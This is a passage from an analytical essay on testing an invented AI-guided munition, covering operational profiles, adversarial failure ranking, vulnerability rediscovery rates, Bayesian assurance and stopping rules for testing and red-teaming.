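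Records of use may also be too short to estimate the frequencies. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which is about groups of cooperating AI programs, handles short records by giving a range for each frequency. The testers choose how many imaginary observations to add to the log, but not their categories. Suppose an army has logged 98 missions, none of them with decoys, and the testers add two imaginary ones. The estimated share of missions with decoys would be zero if neither imaginary mission had them and 2% if both did. Over 10,000 missions, that is a range of 0 to 200 missions with decoys.

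### Ranking regions A, B and C

In the invented munition example, the failure rates are known exactly. Multiplying each by 10,000 missions gives the expected number of failures:

| Region | Failure rate (q) | Expected failures in 10,000 missions | Chance that 1,000 tests from the profile find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dusk and fog | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 63% |
| C: timing fault | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.1% |
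| B: decoy arrangement | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.01% |

Region A accounts for 99.9% of the expected failures. A single test drawn from the profile has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing A, and repairing A prevents ten failures, so the test prevents 0.01 failures on average. Even if testers were certain to find B, repairing it would prevent only 0.001. By this measure, they should not run even one test on B while A may still be there.

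Even large errors in the estimates would leave A at the top, since its failure rate is a thousand times that of C. The order of C and B is much less certain. A tenfold error could make them equal, and errors of that size are easy to make when estimating the likelihood of events that nobody has ever observed.

### Writing the enemy into the profile

The ranking is valid only if the system's weaknesses do not affect the operational profile. In Frankl and colleagues' model, finding or missing a failure region never changes how often its conditions arise. The model therefore would not fit an enemy who could learn which decoys work and use them more often.

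Some researchers who use profiles explicitly leave attackers out. Zhao and colleagues restrict operational adversarial examples to natural disturbances because attackers' behaviour is hard to predict with a probability distribution. Zhao's 2026 paper likewise treats security as a separate matter that needs its own threat analysis.

Defenders of the profile would still include the enemy in it, and could do so by extending Wiesbrock's method. His profile already includes a train and two cars as moving actors. A military version could add an enemy crew, assign a probability to the crew setting out decoys, and make how it arranges them depend on what it knows about the munition.

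Wiesbrock's own demonstration is much simpler. It gives the actors' properties uniform probabilities and leaves out even drivers' tendency to slow down near a crossing. A modeller could add that tendency by watching traffic, but the enemy crew is harder to add because testers who have not found region B do not know which arrangement to make more likely.

The modeller could use a range of possible profiles instead of one, as Zhao suggests when nobody can justify exact frequencies. But if the range covers both an enemy that knows about region B and one that does not, B could rank first or last.

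Testers could also wait until the enemy's behaviour changes and then update the profile. Wiesbrock's method lets them reweight old results to match a new profile, so they would not have to repeat every test. It works only if the old tests included the conditions that have become common. 1,000 tests drawn from the munition's original profile would together have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the arrangement in region B, so there would almost certainly be no result to reweight.

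## Mathematical models of an adversary who chooses the conditions

An operational profile describes how often conditions arise in use, but an enemy trying to defeat the munition may look for conditions that have rarely arisen. Computer security researchers have modelled this kind of search for more than 20 years because a flaw in a program, like region B, may do no harm until somebody searches for it.

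### Anderson's attacker and defender

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined an attacker and a defender searching for bugs in a program the size of Windows 2000. The program has a million bugs, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours, so random testing would take a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and steal a list of informers. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

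Each bug is very rare, but a million of them together cause a failure about once every 1,000 hours. Paddy can therefore expect to find one bug in his first year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in the same year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Those figures don't follow from the inputs. The chance of finding a given bug in t hours of random testing is

1 − e^(−t / 1,000,000,000)

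which is about 1% when t is 10 million. Brian therefore finds about 10,000 bugs, and the chance that Paddy's is among them is 1%. The figures in the paper would be roughly right for a defender with 100 million hours a year.

The corrected numbers make Anderson's conclusion stronger. He expects Brian to find Paddy's bug within ten years, but the chance of that is below 10%, and Paddy will have found about nine more by then. Brian's repairs also hardly slow Paddy down. If Brian repaired all 10,000 bugs he found in his first year, Paddy would need about 1,010 hours to find a bug instead of 1,000. Anderson returned to the example in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, where he gave the defender a million hours and said there was "very little chance" of finding the attacker's bug. Under the formula, that chance is 0.1%.

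Testers would be in Brian's position if a munition had a great many failure regions as rare as B. Anderson considers some ways Brian's position might be better. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, so Paddy needs 100 times the effort. Anderson thinks Paddy could get it by recruiting 100 volunteers or trading information with other attackers, and Brian's chance of having found any particular bug is still 1%.

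A fix that removes many bugs at once may help more. If half the bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, a new compiler might remove all of them. Paddy would then need 2,000 hours to find a bug, which only doubles his work. But half a million bugs with one fix count as a single failure region, and Brian would hit that region within about two hours of starting. The example is so discouraging because each of the remaining bugs needs its own repair. Nobody knows whether the weaknesses of a target-recognition system mostly share a fix, as the stack overflows do, or mostly need separate repairs.

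Anderson also suggests making the security-critical part small enough to search thoroughly. Suppose that part is a thousandth of the program and contains 1,000 bugs, and that concentrating on it makes each bug a thousand times quicker to find. Paddy can concentrate on it too, and still finds about one bug a year. But Brian's 10 million hours now give him a better than 99.99% chance of having found the same bug. On a munition, the small part might be a separate check that prevents the warhead from arming outside a fixed area, regardless of the target-recognition software's output. Anderson doubted that software companies would accept such a design, because it makes work harder for application developers.

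An army can also try to make failures harder for the enemy to find than for its own testers. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, by Anderson, models the effect of such secrecy. After t hours of testing and repair, a large system fails at a rate of roughly K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. If secrecy makes bugs λ times harder to find for the attacker but not for the testers, the attacker encounters failures at a rate of K/(λt). If the testers worked under the same secrecy, they have done only t/λ hours of effective testing, so the two λs cancel and the attacker is no worse off than without secrecy. Testers with full access to a munition therefore have an advantage over an enemy who has only observed it in flight, but they lose much of that advantage if the enemy captures one intact.

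These results assume that there are many independent bugs, that people find them at random and that engineers fix them at once. Anderson gives examples where the assumptions fail. Few outsiders paid attention to the processors that protect cash machine PINs until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and many more soon followed. He also thinks evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack the product later. After a broadcaster encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption.

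### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Brian's 1% depends on both men searching at random. If they tended to notice the same bugs, his repairs would protect the computer much better.

In a simple model, a munition has 100 regions that an enemy could exploit. The enemy will find one of them, and the testers find and repair ten. If the two searches are random and independent, there is a 10% chance that the repairs include the enemy's region. The chance is 100% if both sides use the same method and come across the regions in the same order, and zero if they look in different places. The testers would report ten repairs in every case, so they could not tell from their own records how much protection the repairs gave.

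Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that overlap is probably small. He assumed that any remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one somebody finds, since different researchers examine different parts of a program. He then compared the cost of publishing a flaw with the cost of keeping quiet. Publishing it along with a fix leads to attacks on everyone who has not installed the fix, at a cost of C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too, which happens with probability p. There is then a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, before the flaw becomes public anyway. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if

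p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If public attacks do four times as much damage as secret ones, p has to be above 80%. An army can avoid much of this problem by updating its munitions without disclosing the changes. It still has to pay for the search and the repair, which give it no protection if the enemy would never have found the region.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment checked Rescorla's assumption against Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 flaws the bulletins credited to outside finders, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders. In one case, three people reported the same flaw within about two months. The 7.7% figure is probably an undercount, because Microsoft usually released a patch within a few months, leaving little time for others to find the same flaw, and may not have credited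 every finder.

Even so, 7.7% is far more overlap than random search in a very large pool would produce. In Anderson's program, a second attacker with 1,000 hours would have a one in a million chance of finding Paddy's bug. Ozment suggests that the overlap occurs because people use similar tools, the critical part of a product may be small, and many people look for a new type of flaw once they hear of it.

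Later estimates vary. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined data on more than 200 secret exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. After a year, outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile, and the average exploit lasted 6.9 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the data measure how often flaws became public, so they would not include discoveries that a rival government kept secret.

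In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports for more than 2,600 software flaws and found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, with rates of 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it within days of each other.

These studies estimate how often one party finds a flaw that another has already found. For testers, this is the share of their repairs that fix flaws an enemy would otherwise have exploited. Testers also need to know what share of the *enemy's* discoveries their repairs remove, which can be very different. In Anderson's example, Paddy would have found only one in a million of the bugs that Brian repairs, while Brian has found 1% of the bugs that Paddy knows. A defender who searches far more than the attacker will waste most repairs, even if they remove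 a useful share of the attacker's options. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, adds that a report's value depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own experts could find and patch it.

AI seems to be increasing the overlap. In April 2026, Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the maintainers were still keeping them secret. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. Linux has since changed its rules with a new reporting guide that covers bugs found by AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). These bugs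 now go through a public process, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026). Keeping them secret only delays the fix, because AI finds the same bugs so quickly.

But the overlap is uneven. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models the code of 20 software projects as it stood at the start of 2025, and compared the models' findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best run found only 20.8% of those bugs, although about 85% of the models' findings were real. The models agreed with each other much more than with the maintainers. Other models found 87% of the maintainers' bugs that one model found in all nine of its runs, but only about 5% of those it missed every time. Yet on average only 57% of the findings from one run of that model appeared again in another. Paina and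 colleagues describe a stable core of bugs that the models find repeatedly and a practically endless supply of rare ones.

Testers who use the same kind of AI as the enemy would probably find the core and repair it. With the rare bugs, they would be closer to Brian's position. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) suggests that differences in ability matter too. In its tests, three other AI models had 18 attempts each at finding six bugs linked to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2 never. Testers with much better tools than the enemy may spend a lot of money repairing bugs the enemy could not have found, while testers with worse tools may miss bugs it will find.

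All of these figures are about software, and there seems to be no public count of how often two armies find the same arrangement of decoys. They are probably a fair guide if both sides search by running simulations of a captured or copied munition, but a much weaker one if the enemy experiments with real decoys in a field.

### Why a fixed probability misdescribes an opponent

Even a reliable estimate of what an enemy knows would not tell us how often the enemy will use that knowledge. Terrorism analysts faced this problem when they tried to rank possible attacks. Several methods for protecting US infrastructure calculated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it would succeed (vulnerability) and the damage it would do (consequence).

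Louis Anthony Cox criticized this formula in a 2008 article, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. One of his objections was that intelligent opponents adapt their plans to what they learn, so estimating the probability of their actions directly can give ambiguous or mistaken results. For example, officials who think one depot has a 90% chance of attack and another has a 10% chance might post all their guards at the first. Attackers who see the guards will go to the second depot, so the 10% estimate is no longer correct, even if it was sensible when the officials made it.

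The same thing can happen to a test programme. Testers who give region B a probability of one in 10 million will probably leave it unrepaired, which makes it useful to an enemy.

The US National Research Council made a similar criticism in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). The department had treated terrorists' choices, such as which pathogen to use, as chance events with probabilities supplied by experts. The committee recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who make choices to further their own goals, and advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the faults in it.

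Cox recommended models with two levels. For each way of spending the defence budget, the defender works out the attacker's best response, then chooses the spending plan for which that response does the least harm. For the munition, this would mean working out what the enemy would do after each possible set of repairs. But the defender needs to know what the attacker wants and believes. An enemy that misjudges how well its own decoys work, for example, may not choose its best response.

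In *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a way to keep using probabilities when an opponent chooses the conditions. The defender assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible aims and beliefs, then calculates what an opponent with each combination would do. This gives a probability for each action, which the defender can recalculate for every defence under consideration.

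In a simple model for the munition, the enemy wants to protect targets that are equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100,000, and the decoy arrangement in region B costs $80,000 per use. An enemy that knows the arrangement works will use it for the 20% of targets worth more than $80,000. If a partial repair means that the decoys fool the munition only half the time, they save at most $50,000 on average, which is less than they cost, so the enemy stops using them. If the model had instead fixed the probability of use at 20%, the enemy would have kept using the decoys and succeeded half as often.

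The prices and values in this calculation are still guesses, and the enemy may be making its own guesses about the testers. If each side models the other's model, the analyst has to stop at some level. But intelligence officers can at least investigate what decoys cost and which kinds of target an enemy protects. Those questions are easier to answer than how often the enemy will exploit a weakness that nobody has found.

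### Ranking A, B and C with an enemy

The *inducement rate* of a region, a, combines the enemy's knowledge with its behaviour. It is the probability that the enemy knows of the region, multiplied by the share of missions in which it then brings the region about. Adding a to the ordinary failure rate q gives a combined rate for each region. (The sum slightly overcounts missions that would have failed anyway, but the difference is tiny here.)

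In the invented munition example, suppose the enemy learns of region B with probability 0.3 and then uses it in 20% of missions. The inducement rate is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The enemy cannot bring about A or C, so their rates do not change.

| Region | Failure rate (q) | Inducement rate (a) | Expected failures in 10,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: decoy arrangement | 1 in 10 million | 0.06 | 600 |
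| A: dusk and fog | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| C: timing fault | 1 in a million | 0 | 0.01 |

Region B moves from last place to first, and its expected failures rise from 0.001 to 600. That average combines a 70% chance that the enemy never learns of the arrangement and B causes practically no failures with a 30% chance that B causes about 2,000.

The order depends heavily on the two guesses:

| Chance that the enemy learns of B | Share of missions in which it then uses B | Expected failures from B | Place of B |
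|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 600 | First |
| 30% | 1 in 300 | 10 | Level with A |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | Second |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.011 | About level with C |
| 0 | – | 0.001 | Last |

B ranks above A as long as the inducement rate is above about 1 in 1,000, so the order would hold even if the figure in the first row were 50 times too high. This is some reassurance to a tester who believes the enemy is capable and interested, but little to one who has no idea whether the enemy will ever capture a munition.

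The estimate of 600 failures is also based on the assumption that the army never notices the problem. In practice it would probably repair both regions after some losses. If it repaired region A after three failures, A would cause about three failures instead of ten. The diversions in region B have a 30% chance of starting at all, so B's expected failures would be below three only if the army repaired it before the tenth diversion. If the enemy diverted munitions on 20% of missions, it would reach ten diversions after about 50 missions. It could also save the decoys for a large attack and divert more than ten munitions before the army could investigate.

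The new ranking changes which tests are worth running. A test drawn from the operational profile still prevents about 0.01 failures on average, because it might find A. A test aimed at decoys prevents an average of 600 × d failures, where d is its chance of hitting region B, provided the repair comes before the enemy acts. A single decoy test is therefore more useful than a single profile test if d is above about 1 in 60,000. Tests drawn from the profile remain a poor way to look for B, even when it is by far the most dangerous region.

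However, d and the enemy's chance of learning about B are not independent, because both depend partly on how hard the arrangement is to find. If skilled testers who have the munition's software would hit B less than once in 60,000 tries, a 30% chance that the enemy finds it looks too high, unless the enemy can run far more trials than the testers or already has some hint about where to look. A tester who uses a low d and a high inducement rate in the same calculation should be able to explain the difference.

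### What the enemy does after a repair

In the delivered-reliability model of Frankl and colleagues, repairing a region removes its failures and does not affect the other regions. When an enemy chooses the conditions, the repair may increase the failures in another region.

Suppose a second arrangement of decoys also fools the munition but is more expensive to set up. An enemy that learns of B also learns of the second arrangement, but prefers B while it works. If the testers fix the munition's weakness to B, the enemy switches to the second arrangement and uses it in 15% of missions, compared with 20% for B.

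| What the testers repair | Expected failures in 10,000 missions | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 0 |
| B only | 450 | 150 |
| The second arrangement only | 600 | 0 |
| Both | Almost none | 600 |

Repairing B prevents 150 failures, a quarter of the 600 that the ranking attributed to it. Repairing the second arrangement alone prevents none, because the enemy keeps using B. Yet repairing both prevents all 600. A tester who valued the repairs one at a time would expect them to prevent 150 failures in total, and might decide that the second repair was a waste of money. Cox also raised this kind of objection to the product formula, because the risks it calculates cannot simply be added together.

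Testers should therefore look for groups of related regions and, where possible, a repair that covers the whole group, like the compiler that removes every stack overflow. Repairing a single region achieves almost nothing if the enemy has many equally easy alternatives, but it may be enough if the enemy's next-best option is much harder.

Displacement can also be an improvement when failures differ in severity. An enemy that can no longer steer the munition towards a civilian vehicle may go back to shooting the munition down. The army loses the munition in both cases, but shooting it down doesn't kill the people in the vehicle.

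### Limiting the worst case

Testers who distrust all these probabilities could assume that the enemy knows every weakness and uses it whenever possible. This avoids guessing at the enemy's intentions but produces a very poor ranking. Every region that the enemy can bring about would get an inducement rate of 1 and 10,000 expected failures, so a decoy arrangement that costs a few dollars would rank the same as one that takes a battalion to build. All million bugs in Anderson's program would also rank equally.

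There is also no natural limit to how powerful an enemy testers can assume, and each increase in assumed power adds regions to the list. A powerful enough enemy could imitate fog with smoke, or plant someone in the factory to trigger the timing fault.

The usual reply is to limit the enemy before ranking anything. Limits on control remove A and C from the list. Limits on cost remove arrangements that cost more than the target they protect, so in the $100,000 example the enemy would never spend $120,000 on decoys. Limits on knowledge cover what the enemy has seen of the munition and how long it can search. Anderson, for example, gives Paddy 1,000 hours a year. Testers can also use a limit on search time to decide how much effort to put in before they stop testing.

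Of the three limits, the one on knowledge probably has the largest effect on region B. A front-line unit that tries ten arrangements a day without access to the software has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of finding B in a year. If the unit would use B in 20% of missions after finding it, the expected number of failures from B is about 0.7, and B ranks below A. An enemy with a captured munition and a computer that tries a million arrangements a day has a 95% chance of finding B within a month. At the same rate of use, the expected number of failures from B is then about 1,900, and B ranks far above A.

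A figure like 0.3 might come from the chance that the enemy captures an intact munition and copies its software. The enemy will almost certainly find B if it does this and almost certainly miss it otherwise, so its chance of learning of B is roughly the same. The army can estimate the chance of capture and copying from how often its munitions fail to explode and where they come down.

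## When testing may stop under each aim

After ranking the failures, testers still have to decide when to stop looking for them. They can calculate a stopping point in advance for likely failures, but they need other grounds for stopping when they test for failures an enemy can cause.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose the munition fails on a fraction p of missions drawn from the profile. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Testers can look for the value of p at which a clean series would be a 5% fluke:

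(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the munition fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 missions. This limit is called the *zero-failure bound*. The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, 3,000 runs would all succeed at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which would also depend on how good the munition was likely to be before testing.

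The chance that 3,000 runs include at least one scenario from a region with failure rate q is 1 − (1 − q)^3000. For the three regions in the invented example, this gives:

| Region | Failure rate (q) | Chance that 3,000 runs find it | Runs for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dusk and fog | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| C: timing fault | 1 in a million | 0.3% | 3 million |
| B: decoy arrangement | 1 in 10 million | 0.03% | 30 million |

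Testers who stop at 3,000 runs will nearly always leave B and C in place. This is acceptable under the likelihood aim, since the two regions together would cause about 0.01 failures in 10,000 missions. Stricter targets require many more runs. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that a claim of fewer than one failure in a billion needs about three billion clean runs.

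If a run fails, engineers can repair the flaw and the testers can restart the count at zero, because the earlier runs tested a different munition. Or the testers can leave the munition alone and allow one failure in a longer series, which takes about 4,750 runs to support the same claim. They have to choose before they begin. Suppose a team plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure, and only then extends the series to 4,750. With two chances to pass, a munition with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 missions would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that figure. Ray and Thakkar avoid this problem by using a wider error margin that holds no matter when the testers stop.

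### Adding what testers already believe

The zero-failure bound is the same for a carefully verified design and a rough prototype that pass the same number of tests. Bayesian methods can distinguish them because the assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when the tests show no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor more or less made up.

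*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the munition fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the assessor uses whichever gives the least support to the claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out what this worst prior looks like. With no failures, it puts the assessor's prior confidence θ on exactly the target rate ε, and everything else just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. After n clean runs, the confidence that the true rate is below p is then

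θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

For the munition, with a target of 1 in 10,000, reaching 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes:

| Prior confidence that the munition meets the target | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. RAND researchers calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills no more often than human drivers. Assessors who were already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, while those who were only 10% confident would need 476 million.

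Stopping after 830 runs instead of 3,000 is only as justified as the belief it relies on. If region A is still in the munition, 830 runs will miss it 44% of the time, compared with 5% for 3,000 runs. The partial belief also cannot support a claim stronger than its own target, however many runs finish without a failure.

A single failure also raises the requirement from 830 runs to about 28,400 if the assessor cannot rule out that a good munition fails as rarely as once in 10^15 missions (the limit that Zhao and colleagues assume for cars). Under the worst prior, a munition that met the target would be practically perfect, so a failure is strong evidence that this one does not meet it. If the assessor can argue that no munition of this kind fails less often than once in a million missions, the requirement rises only to about 7,650 runs.

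### Vague records and new surroundings

Records of failures often lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate how much this matters for a monitor in a self-driving car that either intervenes or lets the car carry on. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, but some logs record only that it failed.

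Knowing the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. After one failure, in one of the paper's cases, an assessor who knows the type needs about ten trillion further decisions without a failure to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor whose log omits it. Under weaker prior beliefs, the assessor who knows the type can never regain that confidence.

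Knowing more can leave an assessor less confident, because the assessor may be unable to rule out that a good monitor almost never intervenes needlessly. One needless intervention then strongly suggests that the monitor is a bad one, and the vague log leaves out that evidence. For the munition, testers should therefore record whether it attacked the wrong object or ignored the right one. If old records don't show this, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest.

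They also examine runs that are not independent. Three thousand flights in one calm summer, for example, might all succeed because the weather stayed easy. If the assessor has even a small doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises at first as successful runs accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because in the worst case a long spell of easy conditions explains the successes.

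Salako and Muhammad's results apply only while the software and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues deal with changes by asking how sure the assessor is that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. Suppose the munition completes its 830 clean runs on a desert range and the army sends it to a war in farmland. An assessor who is certain that the farmland is no harder needs no more runs. By the same formulas, one who is 99% sure needs about 240 more, and one who is 80% sure needs about 2,190. Enough extra runs on the range can even lower confidence, because an extraordinarily good record there is evidence that the range is unusually easy.

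An enemy makes that belief hard to defend. Its whole purpose is to make the war harder for the munition than the range was.

### Estimating what the tests have not shown

Testers can usefully count things other than failures. Ecologists who sample animals in a forest can estimate how many of the animals there belong to species they have not yet caught. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A "species" here is the path an input takes through the program, together with whether the program crashes.

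The *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability that the next test shows something new is

(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

If one test were removed from the series, the remaining tests would still include its species unless that species occurred only once. The share of tests whose species occurred only once therefore indicates how often a further test would find a new species.

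Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had taken 447 paths through the code exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was 0.8 in a million. Since a new kind of crash would also count as a new path, the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals an unknown bug of the kind the tool can recognise. Testers can choose an acceptable limit in advance and stop when the estimate drops below it.

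For the munition, testers would first have to decide what counts as a distinct kind of behaviour. If 100,000 simulated missions showed 20 kinds exactly once, the kinds not yet seen would have a total probability of about 1 in 5,000. Though small, that total could include 2,000 regions as rare as B.

The Good-Turing estimate can also be far too high, because one run may uncover many new pieces of code at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run enters a new part of a program and raises the number of code elements seen once from 4 to 1,021. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the *runs* that contain at least one such element, which gives 3 in 100. In their tests on real programs, this method had about a fifth of Good-Turing's error. Testers who relied on Good-Turing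 would have erred on the side of safety, but they would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping.

### Why adaptive search distorts these estimates

The zero-failure bound and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that tests are drawn the same way throughout, but an adaptive failure search changes how it draws them after every result. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the consequence *adaptive bias*. As the search learns, it becomes more likely to discover a particular error, so its early results predict later ones poorly. In one example in *STADS*, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. The extrapolation for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached new code and covered 83.3%.

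Estimates of how much code a fuzzer could ever reach also tend to be too low. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) suspect that adaptive bias is the cause. They plan to test a proposed remedy, which is to wait until the number of elements seen once equals the number seen twice before trusting the estimate.

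Even a correct estimate from an adaptive search would give the chance that the search finds something new, whereas the army wants to know what will happen on missions. Testers can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each result by the scenario's probability under the profile divided by its probability under the search. Suppose dusk and fog occur together on 1 mission in 1,000, but the search tries them on 1 run in 10. Each of those runs then gets a weight of 0.01. If all of them end in failure, they add 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, to the estimated failure rate, which is correct for region A.

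Reweighting can greatly weaken what testers can claim after seeing no failures. Suppose a search spends 2,700 of its 3,000 runs on a suspicious 1% of conditions and draws the other 300 from the remaining 99%. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate in that 99% is 3/300, so the testers can claim only that the overall rate is below about 1 in 100. With all 3,000 runs drawn from the profile, they could claim a rate below about 1 in 1,000. If the search picks each test by a fixed calculation with no random element, most scenarios have no chance of being selected, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

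### An enemy who picks the scenario

The zero-failure bound limits the total probability of all failing scenarios under the profile. An enemy needs only one failing scenario that it can bring about, and such a scenario may exist however small the bound is. Three thousand clean runs are almost exactly as likely whether or not the munition has region B, so they provide practically no evidence that B is absent.

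Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) offers a way to account for an attacker while keeping the estimate. If the attacker has no more resources than the security assessor and no better fuzzer, Good-Turing gives the chance that the attacker finds something the assessor missed. This is reasonable if the attacker searches the way the assessor does, but the figure applies to a single attempt. At a chance of 8 in 10 million, an attacker who made ten million attempts would expect to find up to eight new paths, though perhaps none with a bug. The stopping rule therefore has to include the number of attempts an enemy can make.

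### Stopping after enough effort

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, proposed measuring security by an attacker's effort instead of by time. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so the years prove little. Effort can include money, working hours, skill, and the study of a similar system elsewhere. Their security function is

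R(e) = P(E > e),

where E is the effort needed for the next breach. R(e) is therefore the chance that the system survives an attack of effort e.

This suggests a stopping rule based on a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy. The testers estimate the enemy's effort, give the red team a stated multiple M of that effort, and stop if the team finds no failures. If both sides are equally skilled and each hour of effort has the same small chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound applies to hours instead of missions. After a test with no failures, the enemy's chance of success is then at most 1 − e^(−3/M), at 95% confidence.

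| Red team's effort as a multiple of the enemy's | Upper limit on the enemy's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |

A red team that only matches the enemy's effort and finds nothing provides almost no assurance. An army could accept a weaker guarantee. If the red team puts in seven times the enemy's effort, there is less than a 5% chance that it finds nothing and the enemy then succeeds, whatever the chance of success per hour. But that figure applies only before the exercise. Once the red team has put in that effort and found nothing, the upper limit on the enemy's chance of success is still 35%.

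For region B, the effort required depends on the enemy. The front-line unit, at ten arrangements of decoys a day, can try 3,650 in a year. The red team would need to try sixty times as many, or 219,000, which would take about five hours on a simulator running a million missions a day. A red team searching blindly would miss B 98% of the time and stop. Its claim about this enemy would still be true, since the unit has only about a 1 in 2,700 chance of finding B. An enemy that runs a copy of the software for a month could try 30 million arrangements, so the red team would need to try 1.8 billion and would be practically certain to find B.

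Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the chance of success stays constant from one attempt to the next. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which lowers the chance over time, but they also learn from failure, which raises it. An attacker who has tried half the possible passwords has ruled them out, and could even sell the list to another attacker. Similarly, an enemy that watches the munition ignore 50 kinds of decoy learns that those kinds didn't work. If learning has the larger effect, an enemy that continues beyond the red team's stopping point will do better than the formula predicts.

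Littlewood and colleagues also asked whether many small attacks are equivalent to one large one. Under the constant-chance model, ten teams working for a month are equal to one team working for ten months, but the single team may get further because it has time to learn. Attackers can also invent methods the defender never imagined, so the defender cannot list all possible attacks in advance. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that they were far from a theory that could measure a real system's security, and Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, followed up with two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward. The multiples in the table are therefore more useful as a check on overconfidence than as a precise guarantee.

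The rule also requires that, after the last repair, a stretch of testing finds no bugs. In Anderson's example of a program with a million bugs, the defender would never complete such a stretch, because he would keep finding bugs and each repair would restart the count. Such a program should stay in testing, but an army with a delivery date may be tempted to stop anyway.

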